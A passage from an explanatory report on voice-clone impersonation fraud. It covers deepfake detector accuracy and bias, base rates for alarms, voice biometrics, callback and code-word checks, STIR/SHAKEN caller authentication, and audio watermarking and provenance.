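The penalty is about 0.11 for a fake that scores 0.9 and 2.30 for one that scores 0.1, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

### The traces it relies on

A detector built on a pretrained speech model learns for itself which cues indicate synthetic speech. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026) explains that the early layers of such a model capture acoustic detail and the late layers capture language. The program that produces the final waveform tends to leave traces in the audio's frequencies, which the early and middle layers pick up. Odd rhythm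 or phrasing shows up in the late layers.

Some traces are accidents of how researchers assembled the data. In the 2019 and 2021 editions of ASVspoof, the field's main benchmark series, genuine clips tended to have longer silences at the start and end than fakes, so a detector could score well partly by measuring silence. King describes two trivial ways to beat detectors that depend on such cues: adding noise to the whole clip, or replacing perfect digital silence with the recorded sound of an empty room.

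Physical signs of speech production, such as breathing, might be harder to fake. Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, tested 36 measures of breathing, voicing and timing. Their best system had an equal error rate of 21.4% on familiar data, and a simpler one had 32.8% on unfamiliar data. Both rates are much too high for practical use, but the measures make it easier to see why a system flagged a clip.

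A detection model's explanation for labeling a clip real or fake can be plausible but wrong. Chou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, explain its classifications of audio clips. It labeled one genuine clip fake on the grounds that there were no lip smacks or swallows, and labeled a fake clip genuine on the grounds of a well-timed breath.

### Why one detector scores 0.8% and another test gives 62%

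AASIST is a small detector that was among the best when its developers published it in 2022. Its equal error rate is 0.83% on the 2019 ASVspoof benchmark, which supplied its training data. For In-The-Wild, a collection of recordings found online, Beheshti and colleagues report a rate of 34.8%, and the leaderboard that Lin and colleagues use lists 43.0%. Either rate makes the detector nearly useless on those recordings.

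New speech generators can't be the whole explanation. Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) note in *FairSSD* that 11 of the 13 generators in the 2019 test were absent from the training data, yet AASIST still detected their output. Unlike the benchmark's recordings, however, the ones found online were not clean.

Detection accuracy also depends heavily on the cloning system. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on 300 genuine clips and 300 clones from each system. The table gives equal error rates for some of the systems.

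| Cloning system | AASIST | Median of nine detectors | Lowest and highest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OZSpeech | 0% | 0.7% | 0% and 14% |
| Fish Audio S2 | 3% | 4% | 1% and 12% |
| F5-TTS | 40% | 12% | 1% and 80% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 57% | 34% | 26% and 57% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 49% | 41% | 26% and 49% |
| MGM-Omni | 62% | 35% | 29% and 62% |

Qwen3-TTS made the most faithful clones overall, and they were among the hardest to detect. Fish Audio S2 also copies voices fairly well, but all nine detectors had error rates of 12% or below on its clones. Two-thirds of the clones in the test used the long scam scripts, which is a weakness because length alone may have shifted some scores.

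By contrast, Teffic-Audio had a pooled equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 test collections. "Pooled" means that a single threshold was used for all 14, which is a harder test than averaging each collection's best result. The comparison below shows how much of the difference comes from training.

| Detector | 2019 benchmark | Recordings found online | 14 collections, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, original training | 0.83% | 43.0% | 32.8% |
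| AASIST, Teffic-Audio's training | 16.2% | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| Teffic-Audio | 0.24% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Lin and colleagues retrained AASIST on their own data, which combine 14 collections of fakes with five extra collections of genuine speech. The retrained network did far better on recordings found online but far worse on the benchmark where it had excelled. It may be too small to cover so much variety, since it has 0.3 million parameters and Teffic-Audio has 590 million.

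Using a pretrained speech model improves detection even without more fake speech to train on. Beheshti and colleagues trained a detector only on the 2019 data, using four layers of such a model, and it had an error rate of 4.9% on recordings found online.

The low and high figures can both be true because they describe different detectors on different fakes. Teffic-Audio's results also benefited from training data that include the training portions of several of the benchmarks in the test. This overlap can't fully explain its results, because it scored 1.3% on the recordings found online, which aren't in its training list. The more serious limit is that the 14 collections date from 2019 to about 2024, so they contain no clones from Qwen3-TTS, which appeared in 2026, and Jin and colleagues did not test Teffic-Audio.

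*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on three speech generators released in 2024 and 2025 and found that a detector effective against one could fail against another. The paper's near-perfect results for its authors' own company's detector deserve more doubt than the failures it reports. A simpler system, described in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (Thani, Singh and Singh, 2026), was right about 95% of the time within one collection of recordings and 63% when moved to another.

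### Phone lines, loudspeakers and live calls

The 2021 edition of ASVspoof includes a test on speech sent through telephone and internet-call systems. AASIST's error rate on this test is 11.5%, compared with 0.83% on the clean speech in the 2019 edition. A phone line can hide the traces a speech generator leaves, and compression adds flaws to genuine speech.

Teffic-Audio's error rate on the same test is 2.0%. Its developers damaged half the training clips at random with phone compression, lost data packets, echo, background noise and similar faults. Replacing a simpler noise method with this wider range of faults cut the pooled error rate from 5.9% to 1.5%, more than any other change they tried.

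It is unclear whether real speech that has passed through a neural codec should count as synthetic. Neural codecs turn speech into codes for VALL-E, but they can also compress ordinary internet calls, and King points out that a genuine caller's speech might legitimately pass through one. Yet Teffic-Audio's training data include more than 600,000 clips that count as fake because a neural codec rebuilt them. A detector trained on these data could flag a real person whose calling app uses a neural codec.

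An impersonator may also play a cloned voice into a phone through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone alter the sound and can mask traces left by the generator. Lin and colleagues trained on a collection of replayed fakes, but the leaderboard has no separate score for replay, so it's unclear how much that helped.

Detection errors also generally rise as clips get shorter or noisier, according to *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025). Even if Deborah Del Mastro did hear a clone, most of the speech on her call came from the man who made the demands, so a detector that gave the whole call one score would have mostly scored his speech.

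A live detector could score short stretches of a call separately, but each one is another chance for error. A three-minute call contains 45 stretches of four seconds. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine stretches and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%. Errors in a real call tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but an error rate measured on separate clips is still a poor guide to the error rate for whole calls. Singh and colleagues note that most detectors are designed for complete files and that there is little research on live speech.

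A distressed caller's speech may be harder to classify as real or synthetic than a calm caller's. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) set detection thresholds on speech with a steady emotion, applied them to speech whose emotion changed partway through, and found that such changes expose weaknesses in detectors.

### Video

According to King, synthetic video should be easier to detect than synthetic speech because the picture and the sound have to agree. But many video detectors judge only the picture. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 video detectors and found that nearly all tend to score a real person as more fake when the mouth is still.

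To show how an impersonator could exploit this, the researchers used the test set of the Celeb-DF++ benchmark, which has 178 genuine videos and 5,240 fakes from 22 programs, including face swappers and talking-face generators. They changed only the lip movement in the fakes and measured how many of them each of two detectors still caught.

| Lip movement in the fake | Caught by DFD-FCG | Caught by TALL |
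|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 72.3% |
| Natural | 77.8% | 49.8% |
| Doubled | 50.3% | 29.0% |

Even the doubled movement was within the range of real speech.

Cascone and colleagues trace the fault to FaceForensics++, a video collection that many developers use to train detectors. Several of the methods used to make its fakes reduce mouth movement, and the collection has few genuine videos of people sitting quietly. Its test portion has the same imbalance, so a detector with this fault can still pass the test.

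Detectors also flag some genuine callers as synthetic. In one set of filmed conversations, with thresholds adjusted to that material, the median detector flagged 7.4% of clips in which a real person was silent and 2.8% of those in which a real person was speaking. On a video call, people are therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged while they are listening. A correction for mouth movement reduced this bias for new people in the same collection but didn't reliably reduce it in other collections.

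### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 calls use a voice clone, and that a detector is wrong 2% of the time about clones and about genuine calls alike. It catches 98 of the clones. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 genuine calls, which is 19,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{98}{98 + 19{,}998} \approx 0.5\%$$

or about one in 200. An excellent detector doesn't change this much. At Teffic-Audio's pooled error rate of 1.454%, about one alarm in 150 would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,000, and an equal error rate doesn't reveal how many clones it would still catch at that setting.

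Detection scores can also be misleading if readers ignore how rare fake speech is. Teffic-Audio was trained on equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, so a score of 0.9 means, at best, a 90% chance that a clip is fake when half of all speech is fake. If only one call in 10,000 is a clone, the same score means a chance of about one in 1,100.

A bank can raise the share of screened calls that use cloned voices by choosing which calls to screen. Suppose it screens only callers who use an unfamiliar number and ask for an unusual transfer, which leaves 1,000 calls, 50 of which use clones.

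| | Every call | Suspicious calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls screened | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Clones among them | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 98 | 49 |
| False alarms | 19,998 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.5% | 72% |
| Clones not caught, out of all 100 | 2 | 51 |

Both columns use the same detector. The results differ because the bank's own selection raised the share of clones from one in 10,000 to one in 20 before the detector ran. However, that selection also keeps half of the clones from reaching the detector. These numbers are invented, and a bank would need to know how many clones its own rules miss to choose sensibly between the two approaches.

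### Should a machine screen every call?

The best detectors probably beat human listeners on material that resembles the detectors' training data, but it is not yet known whether they do so on ordinary phone calls. This weakens the argument for using them to screen every call. The players in Müller and Choong's 2026 game made far more errors than Teffic-Audio, but they judged different clips. King cites an earlier experiment in which people and machines were about equally accurate and both struggled with certain kinds of fake.

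Even if they do, it doesn't follow that they should screen everything. Under the assumptions of the million-call example, someone who receives five calls a day would get about 36 false alarms a year and a call using a cloned voice about once every five and a half years. Few people would still heed the warnings by then.

Whether screening every call is worthwhile depends largely on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only prompts a one-minute check, screening the million calls would take about 335 hours of people's time and could stop 98 frauds. That is less than three and a half hours per fraud, which might be well worth it when victims lose thousands of dollars. If the alarm cuts off the call, it would disconnect nearly 20,000 genuine callers, some of whom will be in real trouble. Universal screening is therefore defensible only as a prompt for a quick check, and only for as long as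 people bother to make the check.

### Whose speech sets off false alarms

An average error rate also doesn't show which speakers are most affected by the errors. If a person's speech is unusual for the detector, the detector may mistake it for synthetic speech on call after call.

The strongest evidence concerns stuttering. Yadav and colleagues tested six detectors on 21,855 genuine clips of stuttered speech and found that, on average, the detectors wrongly flagged them more often than genuine clips of fluent speech. However, the stuttered clips came from podcasts and the detectors had been trained on the clean 2019 benchmark, so part of the gap probably reflects unfamiliar recordings rather than the stutter. Phone calls aren't clean recordings either, so callers who stutter may still be wrongly flagged. *HCFD* (2026), a benchmark for medical speech, warns that illness changes rhythm and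 articulation in ways that can make detectors trained only on healthy voices fail.

Evidence on whether detectors are biased by accent is mixed. Yadav and colleagues compared American, British, Canadian, Australian and South Asian speakers of English and found that most of the six detectors were biased by accent, age and gender. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* found no sign that its own detector was biased by age, gender, ethnicity or first language on genuine speech, and the detector's few errors were on poor recordings. Bias may therefore depend on the detector, in which case a buyer would have to test each one.

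Training data seem to affect a detector's gender bias more than its design does. In *DeepFense* (2026), all five detectors trained on the 2019 benchmark had higher error rates for women. When the researchers trained the same designs on a collection in which women spoke about 81% of the clips, all five had higher error rates for men. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that also found more false alarms for men, and argues that a single equal error rate hides such differences.

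Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025), in *SCDF*, tested several leading detectors on more than 237,000 clips in five languages and found that performance varied with the speaker's sex, language and age, and with the program that made the fake. How much such a gap matters depends on the fraud. A detector that handled older voices badly would be little worse against a grandparent scam, where the copied voice is the grandchild's, but it could fail when someone clones an elderly customer's voice to call a bank.

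Resemble AI, which sells a detector, reports much more even results. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested the detector on 10,240 cloned clips and found that accuracy differed by at most two percentage points across gender, age and American region. Because every clip was a clone, the test measured how often the detector misses clones in each group, but not whether it wrongly flags genuine speakers from some groups more than others.

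None of these error rates cover people who speak through a synthetic voice. When Sarah Ezekiel phones a friend, a detector that flags her voice as synthetic is counted as correct, even though she isn't impersonating anyone. More accurate detectors would be worse for her, because a perfect one would flag every call she made. Video detectors might also flag people who use a speech device and keep their mouths still on a call, though Cascone and colleagues didn't test that.

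## Checking whether the caller is the person claimed

Whether a voice is synthetic and whether the caller is the person claimed are separate questions, and someone deciding whether to send money mainly needs to answer the second. A detector can correctly identify Sarah Ezekiel's voice as synthetic and still leave her friend unsure whether Ezekiel is the one using it. Once Deborah Del Mastro reached her daughter at work, she knew that her daughter hadn't been pleading with her on the phone, but nobody has established whether the voice was a clone.

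### Using the voice as a password

Automatic speaker verification compares a caller's voice with speech that the real customer supplied earlier. According to AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, customers of the Irish bank enrol by phoning, confirming their identity with staff in the normal way, and repeating the phrase "My Voice is my Password". On later calls, they say the phrase instead of answering security questions. An impersonator who passes the normal identity check could enrol the wrong voice, so enrolment can't be more reliable than that check.

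In a typical system, software turns the enrolled speech into a speaker vector, the same kind of list of numbers that some cloning systems use. It computes another vector from each later call and scores how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here *a* is the enrolled vector and *b* is the caller's. The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. If the vectors had only two entries, an enrolled voice at (3, 4) and a caller at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. A caller at (4, −3) would score 0.

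The system accepts any caller who scores above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but turns away more customers who have a cold or a bad line. A voice is not a fixed imprint, as Yang and colleagues argue, although AIB compares it to a fingerprint. Some genuine callers will therefore always score badly.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a voice authentication system against cloned speech in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They set the threshold so that the system would wrongly accept only one attempt in 10,000. They used three openly available programs to clone the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers from 20 minutes of speech each. The system accepted 43% of the clones from one program, 56% from another and 83% from the third.

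The error rate is low for strangers speaking naturally, who resemble the customer only by chance, and high for clones, which copy the features that the vector measures. The clones' average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, depending on the program, and two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold high enough to reject most of the clones would therefore also reject many real customers.

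The paper's abstract refers to commercial systems, but the researchers tested one they had trained themselves. A bank may also consider the caller's number or recent account activity, so these percentages aren't the odds of getting past a particular bank's checks. The same weakness has appeared elsewhere. In one test, the verification program in Jin and colleagues' benchmark accepted nearly all of Qwen3-TTS's clones. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how the reporter Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get past the voice check on his own account at Lloyds, a British bank.

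Adding a detector helps less when a fake comes from a program the detector wasn't trained on. The one Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.8% on fakes from programs it had trained on and 24.8% on a small set from eight others.

### What banks and official bodies advise

Hong and colleagues conclude that a voice alone is unlikely to protect an account reliably. Official guidance supports this, although not all of it is about voices. NIST, the American standards agency, tells online services to reject any new password that appears on a list of common or compromised ones. By that standard, anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has a compromised voice, which they can't replace as they could a password. According to a comment from the Biometrics Security iTC, a technical group that works on tests for biometric systems, a draft of NIST's guideline allowed biometrics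 only as part of multi-factor authentication, which combines different kinds of proof. The draft rule applied to biometrics in general, not to voice cloning in particular.

Benda (2026) told the Senate Special Committee on Aging in July 2026 that seeing or hearing someone "can no longer be treated as proof of identity". Banks seem to have reached a similar view, though some still use voice checks. According to PCBB (2026), an American bank that serves other banks, nearly every financial institution uses at least one measure against voice fraud, and most use three or more. The main measures are multi-factor authentication, live voice analysis, staff training and calling the customer back on a known number.

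These measures annoy legitimate customers, and PCBB reports that institutions now regularly receive complaints. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. If a bank added one minute to every call, its customers would spend twelve and a half hours on checks for each flagged call, and some of those calls would be genuine. A bank would do better to save the longer checks for risky requests, such as a large transfer to a new account.

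### Checks that don't depend on the sound

Families and employers can use checks that work equally well against a clone, a human mimic and an old recording.

| Check | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The number still reaches the real person | The person doesn't answer, or someone has taken over the number |
| Shared code word | Both people remember it and have kept it secret | The listener forgets to ask or accepts an excuse |
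| Personal question | Only the real person knows the answer | The answer is online, or the real person gets it wrong |
| Confirmation by a second channel | The impersonator controls only one channel | The impersonator controls both |
| Unexpected request on video | Software can't carry it out convincingly | A performer with a swapped face carries it out |

Calling back works against spoofing because spoofing changes only the number displayed on the listener's phone. A call to the number in the listener's contacts still goes to whoever really holds it. The number needs to come from the contacts, a bank card or an old bill, not from the caller.

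The deception ended when Del Mastro phoned her daughter, Sarah. An impersonator can delay this check, as the man did by keeping her on the line for hours. Someone else can make the call while the listener stays on the phone, which may be why the man asked whether anyone was with her. An unanswered call does not show whether the claim is true. If Sarah had been in a meeting and missed the call, her silence would have seemed to confirm the kidnapping.

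A code word doesn't require the listener to hang up. Arshad reports that Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher who studies how voices persuade, recommends agreeing on one that only the two people know. Her research suggests that people lower their defences when a voice resembles one they know. That is a reason to want proof besides the voice, but it doesn't show that frightened people ask for the code word. Some participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* also favoured a code word, but they too were giving an opinion rather than reporting a trial.

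A kidnapping story gives the caller an excuse for not providing the code word, because the supposed daughter speaks for a few seconds and the kidnapper then refuses to put her back on. A family therefore needs to agree beforehand that if the code word is missing, someone must make another call before paying. Code words also depend on memory, so they are less suitable for some of the people who most need protection.

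A personal question can test a caller without any preparation. In McAfee's account, a man asked his supposed grandchild a question that assumed a grandmother was alive, and the caller claimed to have spoken to her, though she had been dead for years. The question worked well because any plausible guess would have been wrong. Asking for the name of a pet or a school is a much weaker test, since relatives often post such details online.

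Identity questions can also shut out the real person. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes an older New Zealander it calls Georgia, who phoned her bank in August 2025 to discuss her statements. She failed the bank's identity questions and lost access to online banking. Georgia said the staff member was hard to understand, any customer would have struggled with the first question, and the experience made her feel like a scammer. The ombudsman found that the bank had breached no duty. This means the bank was entitled to ask the questions, but it doesn't show that they were a good way to tell Georgia from an impostor.

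Confirming a request through a second channel adds protection only if the listener chooses the channel and uses contact details obtained independently. A colleague's existing messaging account will usually do, unless someone has hijacked it. In the Arup fraud, Arshad recounts, the employee at first suspected that an e-mail was phishing but dropped his doubts because the people on a video call looked and sounded like colleagues. In effect, he treated the call as confirmation of the e-mail. Later orders came by instant message, and the fraudsters had set up all three channels.

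Researchers have tested unexpected requests on video more directly, though mostly by measuring how software performs rather than how viewers judge it. Even the best audio-driven face in *StreamEval* failed most requests, but the performers behind the swapped faces in Firc and colleagues' experiment could do as asked. Such a request could still have exposed the Arup video if, as police believed, it was recorded in advance. But it mainly tests whether the picture is synthetic, so a caller who passes might still be a lookalike, or a stranger claiming to speak for someone the listener has never met.

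Calling back is the best default of the five methods because it needs no shared secret and the listener doesn't have to judge whether the caller seems genuine. A code word or a good question is more useful when the real person can't be reached, such as when they really have lost their phone.

### What a verified phone number proves

Phone companies in North America authenticate caller numbers with a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a data package containing the caller's number, the company's name and a level of confidence (A, B or C), and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The company that delivers the call uses a matching public key to check who signed the package and whether anything in it has changed on the way.

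Certificates tie each key to an approved company. More than 1,900 companies participate in the American system, including over 550 that joined in 2025, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs it.

The software company TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows how often calls with each attestation level reached the company's customers, and how many calls at each level were robocalls.

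| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows its customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

TransNexus puts the total share of signed calls at 54.8%, which is more than the three levels add up to, and doesn't explain the difference.

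Even a correct A rating covers only the number. If a fraudster rents a number and phones people claiming to be their bank, the call still deserves an A, because the phone company knows its customer and assigned the number itself. A call from a stolen phone would also get one. The FCC notes in its *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) that authentication often does not let recipients "know who is calling". Some phones display a tick for a verified number, and a listener could easily take it as a sign that the caller is honest.

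A low level doesn't prove fraud either. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C and that phone companies might then block them or label them as spam.

Phone companies also award the top level wrongly. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice and a false number. It had simply accepted its customer's claim to have the right to use the numbers. TNS (2026), which sells protection against robocalls, found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 carried an A. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

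How much a level A attestation should reassure anyone is less clear. In TransNexus' data, robocalls are half as common among level A calls as among all calls, and about 17% of robocalls carry an A. The FCC quotes another industry figure, that 48% of illegal calls carry one. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because many robocalls are legal and the samples differ, but either one means that a fraudulent call with an A isn't rare.

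A missing signature is weak evidence of spoofing, because many calls arrive without one. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that older telephone networks strip out the signature, even if the first company signed the call correctly. According to TNS, about 85% of the traffic between phone companies is signed at the seven largest American carriers, but only about 20% at the others.

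### The rules in 2026

American phone companies had to adopt STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2023, with some exemptions. In 2025 the FCC proposed giving companies with older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another way of authenticating calls. It also proposed that any phone showing a number as verified should also show a verified caller name. A verified name would help against a stranger posing as a bank, if the phone company checks the name properly, but much less against someone using a relative's stolen phone.

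In May 2026 the FCC proposed writing the three levels into its rules and specifying what a company must do before it awards each one. In July it issued another proposal, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), to make it harder for bad companies to get into the database or return after removal. The database has over 11,000 entries, and phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies listed in it.

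The FCC also wants phone companies to collect a name, a physical address, a government identification number and another phone number from new and renewing customers. Sixteen groups objected on privacy grounds, according to Bode (2026), who argues that the plan would help government surveillance and wouldn't stop robocalls. The objection should be taken seriously because everyone who wants a phone would have to hand over the data, while a fraudster could still use a stolen identity or call from abroad.

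On 19 November 2026 the FCC adopted binding robocall rules, following earlier proposals. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new national-security certifications before they get direct access to American numbers. The vote also barred several Chinese telecom firms from such access, according to Phillips's *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026). The rules may reduce scam calls by limiting which companies can obtain numbers, but they don't help a listener work out who is speaking.

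## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Phone companies can sign the number a call comes from, but not the audio. Someone who makes a recording, or a company whose software generates one, can attach provenance to it, which is evidence of where the file came from and what has happened to it since. Detectors don't have this evidence, so they must infer a recording's origin from its content alone.

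ElevenLabs offers two tools for checking whether it generated a clip. The older one, AI Speech Classifier, predicts from the sound whether the clip came from one of the company's earlier models. The other, Audio Detector, checks for a watermark, a hidden signal that the company adds when it generates a clip. Finding the watermark is much firmer evidence than a prediction, but Audio Detector can't identify clips that ElevenLabs generated before it began adding watermarks.

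A watermark is part of the sound or picture, while a signed record of origin is separate data attached to the file. The record can hold far more information than a watermark but is easier to lose.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

Meta's AudioSeal dates from 2024, but its design is public and researchers still test it alongside newer watermarks. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe two networks that learn together. The first, the generator, listens to a clip *s* and produces a faint second sound *δ* of the same length. The marked clip is simply the sum of the two:

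$$s_w = s + \delta$$

The second network, the detector, has to find *δ*. Before each training clip reaches the detector, the software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each. It replaces most of them with silence, another recording or the original unmarked speech, so that the detector learns where a mark starts and stops. The software then damages the clip with noise, echo, filters, a change of speed or MP3 compression. It most often uses the kinds of damage that the detector handles worst.

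The detector estimates the probability that each of the 16,000 measurements in a second of sound carries the watermark. Training uses the same penalty for errors as for an ordinary detector of synthetic speech, but applies it to every measurement instead of once per clip.

Other penalties keep the mark quiet. People can't easily hear a faint sound underneath a louder one at the same moment and pitch. The software therefore compares the loudness of the mark and the speech in many short windows and frequency bands, and gives the most weight to those where the mark stands out. A stronger mark is easier to find but easier to hear. In a listening test, people rated the marked speech 77 out of 100 on average and the untouched originals 80.

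The detector averages its probabilities for a clip and reports a watermark if the average exceeds 0.5. It can also show which part of the clip is marked, which helps when someone has inserted a few synthetic words into a genuine recording.

The mark can carry a 16-bit tag that identifies the version of the model that made the clip. Some bits may be damaged, so the software picks the registered tag that differs from the recovered one in the fewest places. With four-bit tags, a recovered 1011 would match a registered 1010, which differs in one place, rather than 0100, which differs in all four. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 tags, enough to number the versions of a model but not to store a name, a date and a history of edits.

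### What Google has disclosed about SynthID

Google has published the full method its SynthID watermark uses for text, but has only outlined how it marks sound and pictures. To mark audio, the software first converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, according to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The mark is placed in the frequencies of the sound, or in the pixels of a picture. Google DeepMind (2024) adds that SynthID marks every frame of a generated video. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the soundtrack carries a separate mark, so a check can find a mark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the picture. This could expose a synthetic voice laid over real footage.

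In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Apple will join soon. The detector website warns that it is "not a general AI detector" and that a file with no detectable mark may still be synthetic.

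Rijo found no accuracy rates in the website's documentation. In a 2025 paper, Google's researchers reported that they detected the watermark from a version of SynthID for images 99.72% of the time after the worst alterations they tried, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. That result doesn't show how well the audio watermark survives alteration.

### How often marks survive

San Roman and colleagues edited 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips and compared AudioSeal with WavMark, an earlier watermark from Microsoft. The table shows how many marked clips each system recognised and, after the slash, how many unmarked clips it wrongly flagged.

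| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| MP3 compression | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Compression with EnCodec | 98% / 1% | 52% / 50% |
| White noise | 86% / 4% | 54% / 54% |
| High frequencies removed | 99% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Low frequencies removed | 82% / 60% | 100% / 0% |

With the high frequencies removed, WavMark flagged 100% of the marked clips, but it also flagged every unmarked clip, so it could not tell them apart. The researchers also chose the best threshold for each edit after seeing the results, so both systems would probably do worse in practice.

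Those figures for AudioSeal come from its developers, and an independent test gave worse results. Kumara (2026), in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?*, tested ten audio watermarks. Four survived every attempt to remove them, but AudioSeal and at least three others could be removed while the audio still sounded good. *CRAW* (2026) also reports that software that rebuilds speech with a neural network badly weakens existing watermarks, though the paper proposes a rival watermark.

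Ordinary handling also damages watermarks. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (2026), a review for the European Commission, Serra, Araz and colleagues cite a test of Audiowmark, an open-source watermark that carries a 128-bit message. Common edits raised the share of wrong bits from about 3% to 14%, or from about four bits to 18. They also cite a 2025 study that found every available audio watermark vulnerable to playing the sound through a loudspeaker and re-recording it.

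### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for signed records, which it calls Content Credentials. Suppose a radio station publishes an interview. Its editing software first writes a set of statements, such as who recorded the interview and how the station edited it. One compulsory statement contains a hash, a short code that the software computes from the file's data. Changing even one byte produces a different code.

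The software then gathers the statements into a claim. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, it signs the claim on the station's behalf. A certificate ties the signing key to the station, as certificates tie phone companies to their keys. The station can add a time-stamp from a trusted outside service to show that the file existed by a certain date. If a documentary later uses the interview, the documentary's record can include the interview's record as an "ingredient".

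A listener with suitable software can check three things:

- The signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.
- Nobody has changed the record since the station signed it.
- The hash still matches the file.

None of these checks shows that the statements are true, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges. A station that signs a false account of an interview still produces a valid record, although listeners can tell that the station is responsible for it.

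The hash also makes the record fragile. Serra and colleagues point out that compressing a file or converting its format changes the data, so the hash no longer matches. If a platform does this to an upload but keeps the old record, the check fails just as it would after deliberate tampering. The platform can avoid this by signing a new record that lists the original as an ingredient. If the platform removes the record, the file looks as though it never had one.

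A watermark might help to restore a stripped record, because its short message could serve as a key for looking up the full record in a database. Fletcher raises this possibility in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, but somebody would have to run the database and let other companies' tools search it.

### What platforms do with the evidence

In an audit published in October 2025, the news site Indicator uploaded 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

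By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved at labelling AI-generated content. Indicator posted more than 200 new items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Some failures occur because companies use different kinds of record. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its image generator didn't seem to add Content Credentials. It used another standard, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). The IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

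The audits counted only visible labels, so they don't show how often a platform keeps a record in the file without displaying it. They also didn't test audio. Still, the files came from large companies, most of which say they mark their output. Indicator was also testing labels on content it knew was synthetic, whereas an impersonator would probably try to avoid a label.

### Whether unmarked media would become trustworthy

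If every synthetic recording carried a mark, it might seem that people could trust any recording without one. Pindrop describes a version of this hope for call centres and doubts that anyone could enforce it. The idea depends on three shares: *a*, the share of fakes that come from tools that mark their output; *b*, the share of those marks that survive; and *c*, the share of surviving marks that the person checking can read. If *f* is the share of clips that are fake and genuine clips never set off the check, the chance that a clip with no detectable mark is fake is

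$$\frac{f(1-abc)}{f(1-abc) + (1-f)}$$

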